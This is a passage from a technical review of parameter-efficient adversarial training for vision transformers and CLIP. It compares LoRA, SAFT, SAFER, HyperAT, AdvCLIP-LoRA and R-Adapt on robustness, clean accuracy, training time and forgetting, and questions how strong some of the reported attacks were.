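Suppose the matrix has only two weights, its gradient G is (1, 1), and LoRA's matrix A starts at (0.1, 0). With a learning rate of 0.04, one step of full-parameter training moves both weights by −0.04. A LoRA step moves the first by −0.0004 and the second not at all. With a learning rate of 5, LoRA would move the first weight by −0.05, close to the full-parameter step.

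Using one learning rate for every method may not explain LoRA's deficit in the 2026 comparison, because Lv and colleagues also give one rate, 0.1, for all their experiments, and their FullLoRA kept its clean accuracy. However, many versions of LoRA multiply BA by a constant, which has much the same effect as raising the learning rate, so rates from different code are hard to compare. Rerunning the 2026 comparison with several rates for each method would show how much of the deficit remains when each method uses its best rate.

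The gap in clean accuracy between LoRA and full-parameter training also depends on the optimiser. In *SAFER*, Gopal, Yang and colleagues compared the two methods under SGD and under sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM first moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, then updates them using the gradient at that nearby point. This steers training towards solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights. On CIFAR-10, switching from SGD to SAM cut LoRA's clean-accuracy deficit from 18.5 points to 5.7 with the very small transformer DeiT-Ti, from 7.7 to 5.7 with ViT-Base, and from 6.1 to 2.1 with ViT-Large. The low-rank restriction was the same under both optimisers, so much of the deficit must come from how well each one trains LoRA.

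Poor tuning could also explain why LoRA did so badly on Tiny-ImageNet, where Wang, Ding and Wang measured 4.9% robust accuracy for LoRA and 14.9% for full-parameter training. They suggest that a low-rank correction becomes inadequate when the new task is far from the pretraining data, but Tiny-ImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and the model was pretrained on ImageNet. Yuan and colleagues found a smaller gap on this dataset, with 18.4% for LoRA and 22.1% for full-parameter training, though they used images of 224 by 224 pixels instead of 64 by 64.

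The same doubt affects the evidence that SAFT finds special weights. Wang, Ding and Wang trained four versions of ViT-Base that each updated a different 5% of the weights, on the same schedule, and tested them with a 20-step PGD attack:

| How the 5% was chosen | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.3 | 11.9 |
| Largest pretrained weights | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.3 | 25.4 |
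| Largest gradients on attacked images (SAFT) | 82.6 | 44.4 |

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. A random 5% of the weights accounts for about 5% of the total gradient, while SAFT's selection accounts for 67.7%, so at a fixed learning rate the random selection initially moves about one-thirteenth as much. It may have performed poorly partly because its weights barely changed. The comparison shows that SAFT's weights give the best results at that learning rate, but a fair test of whether robustness depends on those particular weights would tune the rate for each selection.

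Choosing the weights with four different attacks produced sets that overlapped by 83% to 92%, which further supports SAFT's selection. But the highest-scoring weights change during training, and by epoch 10 only 56% of them were still the ones SAFT had chosen at the start.

### Why FullLoRA saved time and LoRA took longer

The two studies' results also conflict on training time. FullLoRA took 8.4 hours to train on CIFAR-10, 25% less than the 11.2 hours for full-parameter training. Wang, Ding and Wang measured 1.63 seconds per step for plain LoRA and 1.12 for full-parameter training, which amounts to 7.1 and 4.9 hours over 40 epochs.

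Neither result matches the earlier count of operations, in which freezing weights saves at most 1 of 23 units with a ten-step attack. FullLoRA probably showed a larger saving because the full-parameter code computed unneeded weight gradients during the attack. Full-parameter training would then take about 33 units, while training with nearly everything frozen would take about 22, or 67% as many.

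Yuan and colleagues also trained only the first layer, which has so few weights that their gradients take almost no computation. This took 7.42 hours on CIFAR-10, or 66% of the full-parameter time. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it took 68%. Both figures are close to the predicted 67%. If the full-parameter code had skipped the unneeded gradients, the figure should have been about 96%.

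If this is right, computing only pixel gradients during the attack, a small change to the code, would save more time than FullLoRA does. It would cut full-parameter training from 33 units to 23, or from 11.2 hours to about 7.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 207 to about 144 on ImageNet. FullLoRA took 8.4 hours on CIFAR-10 and 153 on ImageNet.

LoRA was slow in the 2026 measurements for a different reason. Its corrections add many small multiplications, and a graphics card spends much of its time on each one starting the operation and moving data. The extra arithmetic is too small to make a step 46% longer, since the corrections add about 5.5% to the number of weights and roughly the same share to the arithmetic in each pass. The slowdown is probably greater on a faster card, because the large multiplications finish sooner. Wang, Ding and Wang used an RTX 4090, which is faster than the RTX 3090 that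 Yuan and colleagues used.

With plain LoRA, a trainer could avoid most of this overhead. The weights do not change while the attack runs, so the trainer could add BA to W₀ once per batch, run all the attack steps at the original speed, and separate the two again for the update. FullLoRA can't merge its weights this way because of its layer normalisation.

In the same test, LoRA reduced peak memory use from 6.55 GiB to 6.13 GiB, a saving less than half as large as SAFT's. LoRA's extra modules create some activations of their own.

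Reducing the work in each pass saves more time than freezing weights. Yuan and colleagues also tested AGAT, a full-parameter method that uses the model's attention to decide which patches to drop. It trained in 5.8 hours. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.4%, about the same as FullLoRA's, but its robust accuracy was 42.9%, 4 points lower. Combining the two methods cut training time to 3.9 hours but lowered robust accuracy to 41.0%.

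### Two methods that beat full-parameter baselines

HyperAT, from Lv and colleagues, was more robust than most of the full-parameter models in their tests, but it also trains with more objectives. It uses four losses: plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART and a newer loss called DKL. Each training step picks one of them at random. A small extra network, called a hypernetwork, takes a code for the loss, the layer and the position within the layer, and outputs the LoRA matrices A and B for that position. At the end, HyperAT averages the four sets of LoRA corrections into one, while a variant called HyperAT+ learns how much weight to give each set.

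| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (clean / AutoAttack) | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter, plain adversarial training | 87.2 / 48.6 | 90.0 / 49.6 |
| Full-parameter, DKL | 85.1 / 49.2 | 84.0 / 51.1 |
| HyperAT | 85.5 / 50.3 | 88.8 / 50.9 |
| HyperAT+ | 86.0 / 50.5 | 89.0 / 51.0 |

On ViT-Base, HyperAT+ was 1.3 points more robust than the best full-parameter model. On ViT-Large, it only matched the robustness of full-parameter training with DKL, though its clean accuracy was 5 points higher. Plain full-parameter training had the best clean accuracy at both sizes, and both its clean accuracy and its robustness improved with the larger model.

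Much of HyperAT's robustness probably comes from the number of losses it trains on. With two losses, its robust accuracy on ViT-Base was 48.2%, slightly below plain full-parameter training. It rose to 49.7% with three and 50.3% with four. Each full-parameter baseline used only one loss, so these results don't show what full-parameter training on all four would achieve. HyperAT also trains more weights than LoRA does. For ViT-Base it trains 18.3 million, about a fifth as many as the model has.

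SAFER, from Gopal and colleagues, first trains every layer adversarially and freezes weights only later in training. It uses the size of each layer's gradient to estimate how sharply the adversarial loss rises when that layer's weights change slightly. It then continues training roughly the sharpest 5% of layers with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and freezes the rest, choosing the layers again every ten epochs.

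For ViT-Base on CIFAR-10, full-parameter training with SGD reached 83.2% clean accuracy and 49.1% under AutoAttack, while SAFER reached 86.1% and 53.5%. Full-parameter training with SAM reached 84.5% and 51.8%, so the change of optimiser accounts for more than half of SAFER's gain in robustness and a little under half of its gain in clean accuracy. The choice of layers also mattered, since updating randomly chosen layers on DeiT-Ti lowered clean accuracy from 82.4% to 79.2% and robust accuracy from 50.1% to 45.4%.

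SAFER's results under 20-step PGD are less reliable. For ViT-Base, it scored 72.0% under that attack, 18 points higher than under AutoAttack. The gap for a well-trained robust model is usually a few points at most, so the PGD attack must be missing many adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds.

SAFER is evidence that restricting updates late in training can help, but not that it can replace full-parameter training. Training converged much more slowly when Gopal and colleagues used SAFER from the first epoch. SAFER also has few of the practical benefits of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Its first phase needs the full memory for gradients and optimiser states, and the finished model differs from the original in every layer, so each task needs a complete copy. An epoch of SAFER took 298 seconds on DeiT-Ti, compared with 290 for full-parameter training, because SAM's extra pass takes more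 time than freezing saves.

### Whether updating fewer weights reduces forgetting

With LoRA, removing the update BA restores the pretrained weights W₀ exactly. After full-parameter training, a team can recover those weights only if it kept a copy, which takes 0.34 GB for ViT-Base.

The model can still lose accuracy while the correction is in place. A low rank limits how many directions the correction can act in, but not how large it can be. In the Tiny-ImageNet experiments on CLIP, adversarially trained prompts cut accuracy on other datasets to 25.2% without changing any pretrained weights.

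Freezing 95% of the weights may not protect other tasks either, if the model relies most on the 5% being updated. When Wang, Ding and Wang zeroed the 5% of weights with the largest gradients in an adversarially trained ViT-Base, clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 29.8%. Zeroing a random 5% lowered it only to 81.8%. SAFT updates the weights with the largest gradients, and the translation study described earlier linked forgetting to large changes in important weights.

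In Hwang and colleagues' experiments with ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA lost less of the model's earlier performance than full-parameter training with some models and more with another. When LoRA lost the least, it had often learned little of the new task. A fair comparison therefore requires equal performance on the new task.

For adversarial training, the direct test would be to run TeCoA or FARE on ImageNet twice, once updating every weight of CLIP's image encoder and once using LoRA, and compare clean accuracy on other datasets at equal robustness. None of the comparisons above does this. The closest result comes from testing the CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of photographs of the same ten classes. Clean accuracy was 72.8% for full-parameter training, 70.0% for SAFT and 66.5% for LoRA. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy was 25.1%, 28.2% and 27.1%, respectively. Full-parameter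 training lost more of its robustness on the new photographs, which suggests some overfitting, but it still had the best clean accuracy. Because both sets have the same ten classes, the test can't show whether the models forgot anything else.

### AdvCLIP-LoRA

*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial LoRA to CLIP. Its method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, adds rank-2 corrections to every weight matrix in both the image and text encoders. It trains far fewer parameters than TeCoA and FARE but alters more of the model, because they leave the text encoder unchanged. AdvCLIP-LoRA is trained on 1, 4 or 16 labelled images per class and produces a separate model for each dataset.

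Its attack also differs from ordinary PGD. The published algorithm applies a single perturbation to every image in the batch and carries it over from one training step to the next. The setting τ is the number of times the trainer improves this perturbation before each weight update.

With 16 images per class, AdvCLIP-LoRA gained robustness while losing at most 2.2 points of clean accuracy on average across eight datasets. ImageNet was the hardest case. There, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning of a ViT-B/16 gave 73.4% clean accuracy and 5.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while AdvCLIP-LoRA with τ = 10 gave 67.0% and 57.6%.

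With one image per class and τ = 10, the same method averaged 56% clean accuracy over the eight datasets, compared with 78% for ordinary LoRA. On flowers, clean accuracy fell from 82.5% to 54.0%. A rank-2 correction is near the lowest rank LoRA can use, so updating very few parameters does not by itself protect clean accuracy, and the amount of training data mattered much more.

All these scores come from testing each model on the dataset it was trained on, and the baselines are other parameter-efficient methods. The scores therefore don't measure how much AdvCLIP-LoRA forgets or how well full-parameter training would have done with so few images.

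### R-Adapt and the layers where robustness arises

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested other datasets and examined which layers cause the loss. They took an ordinary CLIP encoder and replaced its parts one at a time, from the input upwards, with the matching parts of a FARE encoder trained on ImageNet. Replacing only the first layer, which turns patches into vectors, raised robust accuracy on Caltech-256 from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first self-attention block raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little.

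On ImageNet, replacing the early layers lowered clean accuracy and raised robustness, as expected from a trade-off between the two. On flowers, which FARE had not trained on, replacing the deeper layers steadily lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Results were similar on food and cars, and with TeCoA. If changes to the deeper layers mostly cause forgetting while the early layers provide the robustness, the choice of which weights to train matters more than their number.

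Their method, R-Adapt, freezes every pretrained weight and makes two changes near the input. A filter blurs out the finest detail in the image, and a fixed matrix A, called an anchor, replaces most or all of the output h of the first self-attention block:

$$\hat{h} = \alpha A + \beta h$$

Here α and β are constants chosen in advance. The simplest version needs no training and takes A from CLIP's response to a blank white image. The best version, R-Adapt⁺, sets α to 0.8 and β to 0.2 and trains A on 2,000 attacked ImageNet images. For a ViT-L/14 with images of 224 by 224 pixels, A would hold about 263,000 numbers, less than 0.1% of the number of weights in the encoder.

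| Encoder | Clean, 16 datasets | Robust at 4/255, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| FARE | 56.2 | 52.8 |
| R-Adapt, no training | 66.2 | 48.4 |
| R-Adapt⁺ | 67.0 | 57.2 |

R-Adapt⁺ lost 2.8 points of clean accuracy, compared with 13.6 for FARE and 20.2 for TeCoA. It also took less compute to train, using 20,000 attacked images (ten epochs on 2,000 images) compared with about 2.6 million for two epochs on ImageNet. The saving comes from needing less data, not from skipping weight gradients, but the two are connected because an anchor with so few numbers can be trained on a small dataset.

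The robust accuracies that Nie and colleagues report are hard to believe. A 4/255 attack lowered FARE's average accuracy by only 3.4 points and TeCoA's by 1.4. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked their FARE encoder at the same budget, its average accuracy over thirteen datasets fell from 61.1% to 32.4%. Differences between the datasets can't account for a gap that large, so the attacks used by Nie and colleagues must have been much weaker. Computing the attacks on the original CLIP and reusing them on the other encoders would explain why the original's accuracy fell to zero while FARE and TeCoA lost little accuracy. The two R-Adapt encoders, which keep the original's weights, lost more, at 17.8 points without training and 9.8 with it. The layer-replacement results on robustness may have the same flaw. R-Adapt's robustness remains unproven until someone attacks it with gradients computed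 through its own filter and anchor.

Clean accuracy, which doesn't depend on the attack, can fall even when no pretrained weight changes, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean the model has forgotten what it learned. R-Adapt⁺ changes no pretrained weight, yet its clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% on Food-101 and from 54.8% to 45.6% on EuroSAT. The anchor alone lowered EuroSAT accuracy to 42.2%, and the filter alone lowered it to 52.0%. These losses come from discarding fine detail and early features that the frozen layers can still use. FARE and TeCoA probably lose some accuracy on satellite images for the same reason, and freezing more weights would not recover that part.
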